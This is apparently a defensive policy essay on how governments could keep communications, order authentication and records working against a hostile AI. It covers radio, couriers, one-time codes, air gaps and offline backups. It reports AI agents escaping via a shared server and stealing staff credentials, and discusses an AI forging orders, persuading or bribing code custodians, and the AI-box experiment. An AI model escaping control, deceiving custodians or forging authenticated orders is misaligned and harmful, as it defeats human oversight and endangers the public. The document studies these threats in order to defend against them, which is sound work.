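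Amateur radio could supply many more operators. The United States has about 740,000 licensed amateurs, although roughly half hold the entry-level licence, which allows little HF voice, and many rarely transmit. They have practised with the government. *SHARES Interoperability Exercise to Use 5 MHz Channels, Involve Amateur Radio* (2016), from the American amateurs' association ARRL, describes an exercise in which SHARES stations, other federal stations and amateurs were to communicate on five shared channels. According to CISA, volunteers in the military's auxiliary radio service can also join SHARES.

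American military units commonly write a "PACE" plan, which lists a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency way to communicate. A unit might use satellite internet first, then local radio, then high-frequency radio, and finally a runner. Such a plan can be less safe than it looks if an intruder could disable several of its methods through the same computer. Against a hostile AI, at least the last two methods should work without any network.

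### Local voice radio

Handheld radios usually work at much higher frequencies, which travel in nearly straight lines and pass through the upper atmosphere. Their range over flat, open ground is about

d = 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

with the distance *d* in kilometres and the antenna heights *h1* and *h2* in metres. Two people who hold their radios 1.5 metres up can talk over about 10 km. Buildings and hills often reduce that to 2 or 3 km. If one antenna is on a 50-metre mast, the range rises to about 34 km.

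Taxi firms, builders and farmers already own many of these radios, and people can learn to use one in minutes. Only one person can speak on a channel at a time. A battery lasts about a working day. Nearby opponents can listen in, jam the signal or locate the transmitter, but the short range limits how many can do so.

Police and fire services now often use digital radio networks in which a central computer assigns the channels. If an AI disables that computer, the radios may lose most of their range. Many have a direct mode that lets crews talk to each other without the computer, and crews should practise using it.

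### Broadcast radio and the dispute over AM

A radio broadcast reaches everyone with a receiver at the same time, so it is the best way to tell the public when the water supply will be on or where to collect food. Medium-wave AM stations have a much greater range than FM stations. Their signals follow the ground for a hundred kilometres or more by day, and at night they also reflect off the upper atmosphere and may travel more than a thousand kilometres.

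The United States can send a national warning through an internet-based system or through designated radio stations connected directly to the federal disaster agency, FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts*. The stations would matter most if the internet were off. FEMA says the 77 stations can reach 90% of the population, and it equips them with generators and backup communications.

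FEMA has been giving these stations stronger emergency studios at their transmitter sites, where staff could keep broadcasting without a link to the usual studio. Brent Talbot, who worked on testing the studios, told Federal News Network that FEMA designed their enclosures to withstand a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Congress required upgrades in 2015, but KIRO in Seattle was only the 14th station to complete the newest upgrade. Other stations may have completed it since.

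Stations can also broadcast false alerts. In February 2013 hackers broke into the alert equipment of several American television stations and announced a zombie attack. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, an evacuation alert went by mistake to millions of people outside the danger area (Townhall, *When the Grid Goes Dark*, 2026). Hackers would find it much harder to broadcast a false alert if a familiar local announcer read alerts at a microphone in the transmitter building than if an automatic alert box sent them.

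Carmakers have been removing AM receivers, particularly from electric cars, whose motors can interfere with reception. BMW, Mazda, Tesla and Volkswagen have dropped AM from some models, according to KJZZ's *Congress is weighing an AM radio mandate* (2026). The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would require AM receivers in new passenger vehicles. The House passed the bill on September 15, 2026, and its Senate version has more than 60 cosponsors, but the Senate had not voted by mid-November. *Radio Races Capitol Hill's Lame Duck Clock to Pass AM Act* (Coats, 2026) reports that the broadcasters' association saw a chance for the bill to pass before the current Congress ends.

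Supporters of AM radio point to its role in emergencies. In 2023, seven former heads of FEMA wrote that the success of the national warning system "hinges on the use of AM radio", KJZZ reports. The Consumer Technology Association replies that few people listen to AM and that the public has other ways to get warnings. Townhall counters that 87% of Americans listen to broadcast radio each week, but that figure includes FM, so it is weak evidence of how many listen to AM.

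TechRadar's *US carmakers could soon be forced to offer AM radio for free* cites an estimate that a bill requiring AM radio in cars would affect 2 to 2.5 million vehicles a year. In a long blackout, the bill's supporters have the better argument, because phone alerts depend on networks that would fail and FM stations cover less ground than AM stations. Their case is weaker against a hostile AI, because a modern car's radio is often part of a computer with its own internet connection. A cheap battery radio with no such connection would be a more trustworthy receiver.

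### Couriers

Couriers are slow to arrive but can carry a great deal. A 10-kilogram bag holds about 2,000 sheets of paper, enough for 6 million characters at 3,000 a sheet, or 30,000 orders of 200 characters each. A driver could take the bag 100 km in two hours, while an HF radio channel at 75 bits a second would take more than a week to send the same text. A pocket-sized drive holding one terabyte would travel just as fast as the bag, but it could also carry malicious software into the building.

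Couriers are better than HF radio for long documents, patient lists and code sheets, while HF suits short orders that can't wait. Couriers work well on regular routes with fixed departure times, and in pairs on important trips. Drivers need fuel, paper maps, passes and a place to sleep.

Couriers can have accidents, get lost, sell what they carry or be intercepted. Nobody can jam them, but cameras and drones could follow them, and one of the AI's human helpers could pose as a courier. In Ukraine, where drones monitor the roads near the front, soldiers still sometimes carry messages on foot because a radio would reveal their position. Some die doing so, so commanders should use couriers only for messages that justify the risk.

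### Radios that are computers

A radio without an internet connection may still depend on software. Old field telephones, hand-operated switchboards, Morse keys and simple AM receivers have no software for an intruder to alter. A modern HF set or digital handheld contains a small computer. Its software could have been compromised at the factory or through a later update. A set that has stayed in a sealed box since before the emergency is much safer, although its owner still has to trust the manufacturer.

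The greater risk is usually the laptop connected to the radio. CISA lists SHARES working groups for Winlink, which sends email by radio; JS8, which carries typed messages over very weak signals; and automatic link establishment, in which radios find a working frequency automatically. All of them depend on computers, and Winlink's gateways often pass mail to the internet. These tools make HF far easier to use, so banning them would be foolish. Crews could run them on computers that have never been online, and practise voice and Morse in case those computers fail too. Sending the 4,050 orders a day also requires a computer or a dedicated modem. Without either, the channel can carry at most 720 orders a day by voice or 864 by Morse.

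### How many sets, batteries and people

Suppose a town of 100,000 people has field telephones at 20 important sites, each 4 km from a central switchboard, with ten spare phones. It also has one HF station with a spare radio, 200 handheld radios for repair crews and food distribution, and ten couriers. The switchboard and the HF station each need about five people to staff them around the clock. The last column multiplies the town's figures by 1,000 for a country of 100 million.

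| Item | Town | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Field telephones | 30 | 30,000 |
| Field wire | 80 km | 80,000 km |
| Torch batteries for six months, changed monthly | 360 | 360,000 |
| Handheld radios | 200 | 200,000 |
| Rechargeable packs for them | 400 | 400,000 |
| HF radios | 2 | 2,000 |
| 12-volt batteries | 4 | 4,000 |
| Switchboard and HF operators | 10 | 10,000 |
| Couriers | 10 | 10,000 |

If each town exchanged 50 orders a day with its regional capital, the country would have 50,000 a day in total. If calls, acknowledgements and repeats took up three-quarters of the time, one data channel could handle about 1,000 orders a day. The country would then need roughly 50 channels, or 100 with separate day and night frequencies, which is half the number SHARES has. With the same allowance, a voice channel could handle only about 180 orders a day, so it would take about 280 channels, or 560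 with separate day and night frequencies. The regional capitals would need a few hundred more operators for their end of these links.

Factories have produced far more than this. During the Second World War, Motorola alone built about 130,000 handheld radios and nearly 50,000 backpack sets for the American army. Staffing was a larger commitment than equipment, and the army's Signal Corps grew to about 350,000 people. Britain also used around 250,000 homing pigeons.

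The country's equipment would cost about $35 million, or 35 cents a person, before batteries and training. This assumes rough prices of $200 for each field telephone or kilometre of wire, $50 for a handheld radio and $1,500 for an HF radio. Cable factories could make the wire quickly, and small workshops could make field telephones, which are simple. Handhelds and HF radios need chips, so a government should buy those in advance. Learning to use a field telephone takes minutes, but learning to choose HF frequencies well takes weeks of practice, and good Morse takes months. Recruiting amateur radio operators would save much of that time. If a country of 100 million had as many of them per head as the United States, fewer than one in 40 would have to volunteer to fill the 5,000 HF posts.

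Receivers for the public would cost much more. A $20 battery radio for each of 40 million homes would come to $800 million. Many households already have one, or a car with a working AM or FM radio, so planners should survey what people own before ordering any.

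## Proving that an order or a person is genuine

Anyone who receives an order by wire, radio or courier needs to know who sent it and whether somebody changed it on the way. People normally rely on a familiar voice, a face on a screen, a style of writing or a known account. A hostile AI could imitate the voice, face or writing style, and it could steal the account. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, collected credentials for the company's staff messaging platform.

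Voices are particularly easy to copy. The Straits Times' *‘20 minutes of terror’* reports that many free apps can clone a voice from a small sample, sometimes only a few seconds long. The copy may not have to be good, because a frightened listener often acts before checking. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-enabled fraud in 2025, according to the FBI.

### Two impersonations

In May 2026, police in Singapore described a fraud in which somebody faked an entire government meeting. The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong* reports that the victim received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Wong Hong Kuan, the secretary to the cabinet. The victim then received an email requesting urgent funds because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz, with a letter that bore the prime minister's signature and promised repayment within 15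 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom call.

The call seemed to include the prime minister, the president, Canada's foreign minister and staff from the investment company BlackRock. According to CNA's *Police obtain footage of fake Zoom meeting in scam impersonating PM Wong*, the fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks. The victim then transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). He discovered the fraud only after he became suspicious and contacted the real Wong Hong Kuan.

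Afterwards, police noticed that the speakers' lips didn't match their words and that all the speech came from one account. The fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud.

A question stopped an impersonation attempt at the carmaker Ferrari in 2024. According to TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, an executive received messages and then a call that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him, and the caller couldn't answer.

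Both checks would be less reliable against a hostile AI. If it controlled the telephone network, it could answer when the victim called the real official. If it had read Vigna's messages, it might know the book. Looking for flaws in the fake is a poor alternative. The Competition Bureau's *Watch out for AI-generated government impersonators* (2026), a Canadian government warning, lists signs such as people who don't blink and voices that sound flat, but better software will remove them. Before the emergency, defenders need to share secrets that have never been on a networked computer.

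### Tables, sealed codes and pads

A secret of this kind is called an authenticator. The simplest is a password, but anyone who overhears it can use it again. Armies have long used printed challenge-and-reply tables to avoid this problem:

1. Two stations hold identical tables with 26 rows and 26 columns. Each cell contains a random letter.
2. The station receiving an order picks a cell and reads out its row and column.
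3. The sender replies with the letter in that cell.
4. Both stations cross the cell out and never use it again.

An impostor without the table has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing the letter, or 1 in 676 if the receiver asks for two. If each order uses two cells and 50 orders are sent a day, a table would last nearly a week.

However, the reply does not depend on the order's content, so an AI that controlled the line could pass the challenge to the real sender, pass the correct reply back, and then replace the order with its own.

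Nuclear forces keep the code that authenticates an order in a sealed packet. American missile crews store theirs in a safe with two locks, and each of the two officers on duty can open only one. When an order arrives, they open the packet and compare the code inside with the code in the order. A broken seal would warn them that somebody might have read the code already. Authentication also depends on people looking after the codes. The president carries a card with codes that prove his identity to the Pentagon, and General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bill Clinton, wrote that the White House once lost track of this card for months.

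One-time pads hide a message completely, but they don't prove that it is genuine. Suppose an order releases 40 tonnes of grain and the pad's random digit for the 4 is 7. The sender adds 4 and 7 and transmits only the last digit of the sum, 1. An attacker who guesses what the order says can add 5 and change the transmitted digit to 6. The recipient subtracts 7, treating the 6 as 16, and gets 9. The order now releases 90 tonnes, although the attacker never saw the pad.

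A two-person rule protects against one careless or dishonest employee. It works best if each person holds only half of the secret code. An office can choose a random number, give it to one officer, and give the other the difference between that number and the code. Neither officer can learn anything about the code until they combine their numbers.

Meeting in person is slower, but it avoids digital imitation if the two people already know each other. Strangers need someone to introduce them, because a person helping the AI could arrive with a convincing uniform and pass. Officials could also hand over the next month's codes at the meeting to save another trip.

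### One-time message authentication

Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter, two IBM researchers, published a method in 1981 that ties a code to the exact content of a message. The sender and recipient share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*. They turn the order into a number *m*, and the sender calculates a tag:

t = (a × m + b) mod p

Here *p* is a prime number that need not be secret, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The sender transmits the order with its tag. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the tags differ.

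If *p* = 101, *a* = 37 and *b* = 58, the tag for order 12 is the remainder when 37 × 12 + 58 = 502 is divided by 101, which is 98. An attacker who wants to replace it with order 13 needs the tag 34, but can't work that out without knowing *a*.

The attacker has seen one equation with two unknowns. For every possible *a* there is exactly one *b* that would have produced the tag 98, so all 101 values of *a* are still equally likely. The tag for a different order *m′* is

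t′ = (t + a × (m′ − m)) mod p

Because *p* is prime, each value of *a* gives a different *t′*, so the attacker has exactly a 1 in 101 chance of choosing the right one. With *p* = 999,983, the largest prime below a million, the tag has at most six digits and the chance is almost exactly one in a million.

Greater intelligence or more computing power doesn't improve this chance. A laptop could try every value of *a* in less than a second, but they would all fit the intercepted message equally well, so the attacker couldn't tell which one was right.

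The proof depends on *a* and *b* being random and secret. The two sides can keep the same *a* for many orders but need a new *b* each time. If they use the same pair for two different orders, the attacker has two equations and can solve them for both numbers.

Longer messages make forgery easier, but only slightly. The sender can split the message into *L* numbers and calculate

t = (m1 × a + m2 × a² + … + mL × a^L + b) mod p

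The chance of a successful forgery is then at most *L/p*. With a six-digit tag, an order of 200 characters, written as 80 five-digit numbers, would give a forger up to 1 chance in 12,500. A longer tag would make that chance acceptably small, though people would want an offline computer for the arithmetic. They could also shorten orders with a printed codebook in which 0417 means "release grain" and 041740 means "release 40 tonnes of grain". The coded order takes one multiplication, which a clerk can do on a pocket calculator.

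An authentication tag can't stop an AI from blocking or delaying an order, so each order should carry a serial number and an expiry time, both covered by the tag. A correct tag also doesn't show that the sender had the legal right to give the order.

### Codes for 5,000 posts

Suppose a country of 100 million people has 5,000 posts, five for each of its thousand towns, and each receives 50 orders a day for 90 days. Most orders would travel over local wire. The number of codes is

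5,000 × 50 × 90 = 22.5 million

With Wegman and Carter's method, these codes would be the changing values of *b*, and each post would also need one value of *a*.

A six-digit code gives a guesser one chance in a million per attempt, which seems very safe for a single post. But an AI could send false orders to all of them. If it sent each post ten a day, it would make 4.5 million attempts in 90 days. For *n* attempts at a code with *K* possible values, the chance that at least one succeeds is about

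1 − e^(−n/K)

| Code length | Successful forgeries expected in 90 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 4.5 | 99% |
| 8 digits | 0.045 | 4.4% |
| 10 digits | 0.00045 | 0.045% |

Six digits would therefore be enough for ordinary deliveries but not for an order that could do serious harm, such as restarting a data center. Ten digits would take very little extra work. A post that receives repeated wrong codes should report them and ask for confirmation by courier. It shouldn't stop accepting orders, because the AI could then cut off any post by sending it a few fake orders.

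Printing the codes is easy. If a page holds 500 six-digit codes, each post needs nine pages. A second copy for the sender brings the total for all posts to 90,000 pages, which weigh about 450 kg.

But anyone with a camera could copy nine pages in a minute and have every code for the next three months. Sealing each day's codes separately would limit the loss, because a post would notice if somebody had opened tomorrow's packet. That would take 450,000 packets for the posts and another 450,000 for the senders. At 20 cents each, all 900,000 would cost $180,000.

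The digits also have to be truly random. People could roll ten-sided dice, but 22.5 million six-digit codes require 135 million digits. At one digit a second, a hundred people working eight hours a day would take about nine weeks. A physical random-number generator connected only to an offline printer would be much faster, but somebody would have to inspect both machines.

Production mistakes can make one-time pads breakable. In 1942, under wartime pressure, Soviet workers printed duplicates of tens of thousands of pad pages. American codebreakers found the repetitions and used them to read parts of nearly 3,000 secret messages, in a project later called Venona. A government that started printing during an emergency might make similar mistakes, so the pads should be printed and stored in depots beforehand. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the same point about tools for an AI crisis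 in general.

Guarding the codes would take far more people than making them. Keeping two custodians on duty around the clock would take about ten people per post, or 50,000 in total. Most could be existing staff at waterworks, hospitals and police stations. The sending offices need stricter protection because they hold codes for many posts. Dividing the codes among regional offices would keep one theft from exposing the codes for the whole country.

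### Can physical and mathematical limits stop a superintelligence?

One-time authentication and the hand-operated power switches that Gruetzemacher proposes both rely on the idea that some limits apply even to a superintelligent AI. He credits the idea to Geist and Moon, who wrote the RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025).

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, develop this into a method for engineers. They start with basic limits, build procedures on them, add working practices that people can follow, and state exactly what the attacker can do. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, the pair move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. The last layer of protection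 is a one-time pad made from true randomness.

The hypothesis is that each layer would use up some of the AI's time, computing power or energy and increase the chance that people notice it, without guaranteeing a perfect defence.

These limits don't all offer the same protection. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several that would apply to any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the time it takes to build things, and the Landauer principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. If an AI tried every key of a 256-bit cipher at room temperature and erased just one bit per attempt, the search would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 3 × 10^22 years.

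But that calculation assumes the AI has to try every key. Nobody has proved that ordinary ciphers have no shortcut, and a very intelligent attacker might find one. One-time pads and Wegman and Carter's tags don't depend on there being no shortcut, so the RAND argument is strongest for them. It is weaker for ordinary ciphers, and weaker still for shielded rooms and isolated computers, which people have to build and maintain correctly.

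The practical objections are serious. Human attackers have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. If AI improved quickly, governments might also have too little time to inspect and strengthen their systems.

Defenders would also have to secure weapons, waterworks, food supplies, vehicles and laboratories, because an AI could look for a weakness in any of them. It might avoid the defences by inventing a new weapon, or kill some people to frighten the rest into surrender. Gruetzemacher, who favours this approach, wants experts to list every condition that keeps recovery possible. He admits it is unclear which organisation could manage such an ambitious project, and that many of the measures may achieve little unless most of the world adopts them.

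These objections are convincing against a plan to make the whole world safe from a superintelligence, but much less so against supplying printed codes to a few thousand posts. That job has a definite end and uses well-understood methods. It would also help against ordinary hackers and foreign governments. But even if it succeeded completely, an AI could still try to get the codes from the people who hold them.

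### Deceiving or recruiting the code holders

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might get around a security system by persuading or deceiving people. They consider this method uncertain and think it could expose the AI, and they recommend requiring several people to act together.

The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with members of the public, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers subtracted the change seen after a chat on an unrelated topic.

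Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and were competing for a £1,000 prize. Coaching helped them only slightly, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their old conversations. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in around 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at noticing false ones.

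In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased donations by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased them by 7 pence. The effects on opinion mostly faded. The AI's fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later.

It is hard to say how much of this would apply to code custodians. Changing somebody's mind about a policy, or getting 21 pence from them, is much easier than persuading them to betray their country. The participants had also volunteered for the conversations and had no reason to distrust a stranger. But an AI could approach thousands of custodians and would need only a few to agree. Its influence would fade, but that would give little protection because a custodian can photograph a code sheet in seconds.

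Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested something closer to the custodian's job in the early 2000s. He played an AI that had to talk a human guard into releasing it, and reportedly won three of five games. The results show that some guards give in, but he kept the conversations private, so outsiders can't tell why.

Paying an insider for cipher keys may work better than arguing them into handing the keys over. In the late 1960s John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to sell the Navy's keys, so the Soviets didn't have to break its ciphers or persuade him. His spy ring lasted until 1985.

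A two-person rule makes this much harder. Suppose 1% of custodians would cooperate with an AI. If one custodian is on duty at each of the 5,000 posts, the AI could expect help at 50 of them at any moment. If two have to cooperate and their decisions are independent, the expected number falls to

5,000 × 0.01² = 0.5

Real decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because colleagues talk and one recruit might bring in the other. Managers could reduce this risk by changing the pairs often and choosing people from different organisations, such as a police officer and a hospital administrator. Custodians also need a duress code, which looks normal to whoever is threatening them but warns the recipient.

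Deception is easier to guard against than bribery. A genuine sender already has the codes and never needs to ask for an unused one, so custodians can refuse every such request, no matter how urgent it sounds or who seems to be calling. They should also refuse to discuss orders with the sender. A 200-character order contains only about 35 words, fewer than the slowed-down AI wrote in each reply. If an order is unclear, the custodian can ask for a corrected version with a new code.

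## Keeping records and plans on paper and offline computers

Defenders need copies of the records they use to carry out orders, either on paper or on computers with no network connection. Most such records now exist only on networked computers. An AI could erase or quietly change them, and the defenders might have to switch those computers off themselves. Even a genuine order to release 40 tonnes of grain is hard to carry out if nobody can find the list of warehouses or the number of people to feed.

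### What an air gap stops

An air-gapped computer has no network connection to other systems, so an intruder elsewhere can't log in to it, send it commands or watch what its users do. But the separation has to be complete, since one shared server was enough to let OpenAI's agents out in July 2026.

People still need to move data in and out, and trouble can travel with it:

- Someone may plug in an infected USB stick. This happened to the US military's classified networks in 2008, and the clean-up took about 14 months.
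- An engineer may service isolated equipment with a laptop that was on the internet that morning.
- A supplier may deliver software or a spare part that an intruder has already altered.
- An insider may copy data onto a disc, as the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning did with hundreds of thousands of secret documents in 2010.

The best-known failure of an air gap is Stuxnet, the worm that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, and it probably ruined about 1,000 of them. The earliest infections researchers traced were at Iranian companies that may have supplied the plant. The worm also spread to roughly 100,000 computers around the world.

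Stuxnet could work without a connection to its makers because they wrote its instructions in advance. To do that they needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and they couldn't easily correct a wrong guess afterwards. An AI would have the same difficulty, because the control computer in a waterworks couldn't run a trillion-parameter model and the AI could send across only a small program written beforehand. An air gap is therefore well worth having, but somebody has to check everything that crosses it.

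The safest way to move data onto an offline computer is to have a clerk type it in from a sheet of paper. For larger amounts of data, write-once discs are better than USB sticks, because the offline computer can't add anything to a finished disc. Some power plants also use data diodes, optical links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. These let engineers monitor readings from outside without allowing anyone to send commands in through the link.

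### Why disconnecting a computer doesn't clean it

Unplugging a computer doesn't remove what is already on it. Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides public health care for about five million people, had this problem in May 2021. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the HSE's board, traces the attack to an employee who opened a malicious spreadsheet on March 18. The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network before they launched ransomware, which locks files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

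Any backup from those eight weeks might have contained the attackers' tools. Many intruders stay hidden for longer. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, cites an IBM review in which organisations took 207 days on average to notice a data breach. An office that kept only six months of backups could have no clean one left, so some copies should stay in storage for years.

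A clean rebuild requires several steps:

1. Technicians erase the computer completely. They replace it if an intruder might have altered the built-in software that starts it.
2. They install the operating system and programs from write-once copies that predate the intrusion. On a clean machine, they calculate each copy's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with a printed list.
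3. They issue new passwords and keys, since the intruder may have the old ones.
4. They restore recent data, but no programs. Staff can check a list of patients against paper, whereas few people could tell that somebody had altered a program.
5. They reconnect the machines in small groups and watch for signs of the intruder.

The HSE followed the last step carefully. Where investigators had found traces of the attackers, hospitals ran their internal systems first without the internet, then with a few approved connections, and then normally, in a process that lasted until September 10. But the HSE relied heavily on unlocking and cleaning its existing machines, which may be an acceptable risk against criminals who want money but would be a poor one against an AI that had hidden a way to regain access.

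Rebuilding everything would take much more work. The HSE had over 70,000 computers and other devices and about 350 IT staff. At one hour of hands-on work per device, the whole staff would need five 40-hour weeks, and servers would take longer. Sealed spare computers would let the most important hospitals and waterworks start sooner.

### Four months of disruption in Ireland

To stop the attack, the HSE switched off all its systems, including those the attackers hadn't touched. Email and networked phones stopped working, so staff went back to pen and paper, fax machines and meetings in person.

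According to The Stack, 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. The Irish News reported that outpatient appointments fell by 70–80% in the first week (*Hack of Republic's health IT system has had catastrophic impact*, 2021). By the time technicians had cleaned 14,000 devices, hospitals were seeing only about half their usual 14,000 outpatients a day (Irish Examiner, *Outpatient appointments at just 50% of normal levels*). At Children's Health Ireland, inpatient activity was down 40% in May and 28% in June, according to the Medical Independent (2021). The pandemic caused some of the cancellations, and the auditor says its effects are hard to separate from those of the hack.

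Radiotherapy stopped at five public centres, and the HSE arranged for urgent patients to go to private hospitals. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* explains that radiotherapy departments are particularly vulnerable because they handle so many images and treatment plans that they have largely given up paper.

Within a week, the attackers released the key to unlock the files, although the HSE says it paid nothing. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications by June 14. Unlocking every server and restoring 99% of the applications took until September 21, 130 days after the attack. PwC thinks recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key, with significant loss of data, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

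PwC found that the parts of the health service that still used paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients. Staff who had never worked on paper found the change harder and risked missing information in an unfamiliar format. Hospitals used runners to carry laboratory samples and results, and whiteboards to show which beds were free. One surgeon asked where a patient was, not knowing that the patient had already had the operation.

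The auditor adds that updating records on paper was slower, and that staff may have left out details that a computer would have prompted them to enter. Some patients received temporary record numbers, which staff later had to match to their original ones. A statement to the Oireachtas (2021), Ireland's parliament, says that one hospital group cancelled about 10,000 appointments and procedures and, two months after the attack, had five teams typing in its paper records. The HSE says it will never recover some of its data. It spent €51 million dealing with the attack in 2021, but couldn't say how much staff time the paper records had taken.

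This is good evidence that paper can keep basic care going for weeks, and that hospitals treat fewer patients and make more mistakes while using it. Ireland still had electricity, mobile phones and working private hospitals throughout. Hospitals without these would probably do worse.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government lost a large amount of data without any attacker when a battery fire broke out at its data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* counts 647 affected systems, of which the fire destroyed 96. The fire disrupted the postal service, the emergency call service and public warning systems, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*. Two weeks later the government had restored only 157 of the 647 systems, or 24%, according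 to Breached.Company's *A Single Battery Fire Brought Down an Entire Government* (2025).

The worst loss was G-Drive, where officials stored their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. Reported figures for the number of officials affected range from 125,000 to 750,000.

Their accounts of the other destroyed systems also differ. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* says 95 of the 96 had backups, while Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none had server disaster recovery. Both could be true, because a backup is only a copy of the data, whereas disaster recovery also requires another computer ready to use it. A country with good backups could still be without services for weeks while it looked for replacement computers.

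G-Drive's 858 terabytes would have fit on 48 tape cartridges of a common 18-terabyte type, at a cost of roughly $5,000 plus the drives. So the reported reason for not backing it up, its size, isn't convincing. A tape on a shelf also can't be reached over a network until somebody loads it. Paper would have been impractical, because the same data at 3,000 characters a sheet would fill about 286 billion sheets.

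### Printed plans

Emergency plans are short enough to print, but organisations often don't print them. PwC found that Irish hospital staff couldn't reach some of their recovery instructions because no printed copies were available. Staff also had to draw up phone lists and equipment lists during the emergency. PwC recommends keeping network diagrams and equipment lists in an online store for the next attack. That would be dangerous against a hostile AI, which might find them there.

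The British retailer Marks & Spencer had to work by hand after a cyberattack in April 2025. It stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and told investors that manual processes had increased its waste and logistics costs. IBTimes UK's *What Does NCSC Say About China's Role* puts the company's loss at about £300 million. Manual work helped, since most shops stayed open, but that total doesn't separate the cost of manual work from other losses.

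Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises companies to store their response plans offline or on paper, and to include ways to communicate without their usual systems, SC Media UK (2025) reports. The plans should also cover how to keep operating and how to rebuild, according to Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*. This advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow. Plans for use against an AI should also name who may order a shutdown and which systems to rebuild first. Every page needs a date so staff can recognise and replace old copies.

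### Going back to paper on purpose

In July 2013, Russia's Federal Guard Service, which protects the president, advertised for 20 electric typewriters for about $15,000 in total (The Moscow Times, *Federal Guards to Buy Typewriters to Avoid Eavesdropping*). An unnamed source in the newspaper Izvestia linked the order to WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). But another source at the service said it had planned the purchase for more than a year (Antara News), and Snowden's revelations had begun only that June. Experts cited by RFE/RL said some Russian ministries and security services were still using typewriters. The order was probably at least as much a routine replacement as a return to old technology.

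A typewriter protects a document from remote theft, but it can be bugged. In 1984, American investigators found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters from US diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union. The bugs had been using radio to send what the staff typed to listeners outside. A manual typewriter is much harder to spy on.

Paper ballots protect the evidence of how people voted. The Netherlands returned to them in 2008, after campaigners had shown that they could alter the software in Dutch voting machines. Officials can still count paper ballots by machine and then check a random sample by hand. In a contest between two candidates, if the reported result is correct, the number of ballots they need to check is about

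n = 2 ln(1/α) / m²

where *m* is the winner's margin as a fraction of the votes and *α* is the largest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong result. If *α* is 5%, a 10% margin requires about 600 ballots and a 1% margin about 60,000, almost regardless of how many people voted. In a very close race it is simpler to count everything. Georgia did this in November 2020, when officials counted about five million ballots by hand in roughly a week. The winner stayed the same, but they found several thousand ballots that counties had missed. Such a check is only as good as the guards who looked after the ballots.

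Paper and offline computers have different costs:

| Method | What it protects | Speed | Copying | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewritten documents | Secrets | Several minutes a page | A few carbon copies at a time | By hand |
| Paper ballots with audits | Evidence of the vote | Hours by machine, days by hand | Forbidden | Random samples |
| Printed records | Facts people need during an outage | Quick to read, slow to update | By photocopier, if there is power | By name or number |
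| Offline computer | Large collections of records | Almost normal | Easy, on disc or tape | Normal |

An offline computer is much more convenient than paper, but it needs electricity and its users have to trust its software. The most urgent records should therefore be kept both on paper and on an offline computer.

### Which records to copy first

| Record | Use in an emergency | Offline form | Update |
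|---|---|---|---|
| Network maps and equipment lists | Disconnecting and rebuilding systems | Paper at each site | After every change |
| Engineering drawings | Repairing water, power and gas systems | Paper at each site | After every change |
| Medical records | Treating patients safely | Printed summaries, with full records on tape | Daily to monthly |
| Population register | Rationing and finding people who need help | Offline computers, with short printed lists | Monthly |
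| Payroll | Paying essential workers | Printed names and usual pay | Every payday |
| Land register | Settling ownership disputes | Tape or microfilm | Monthly |

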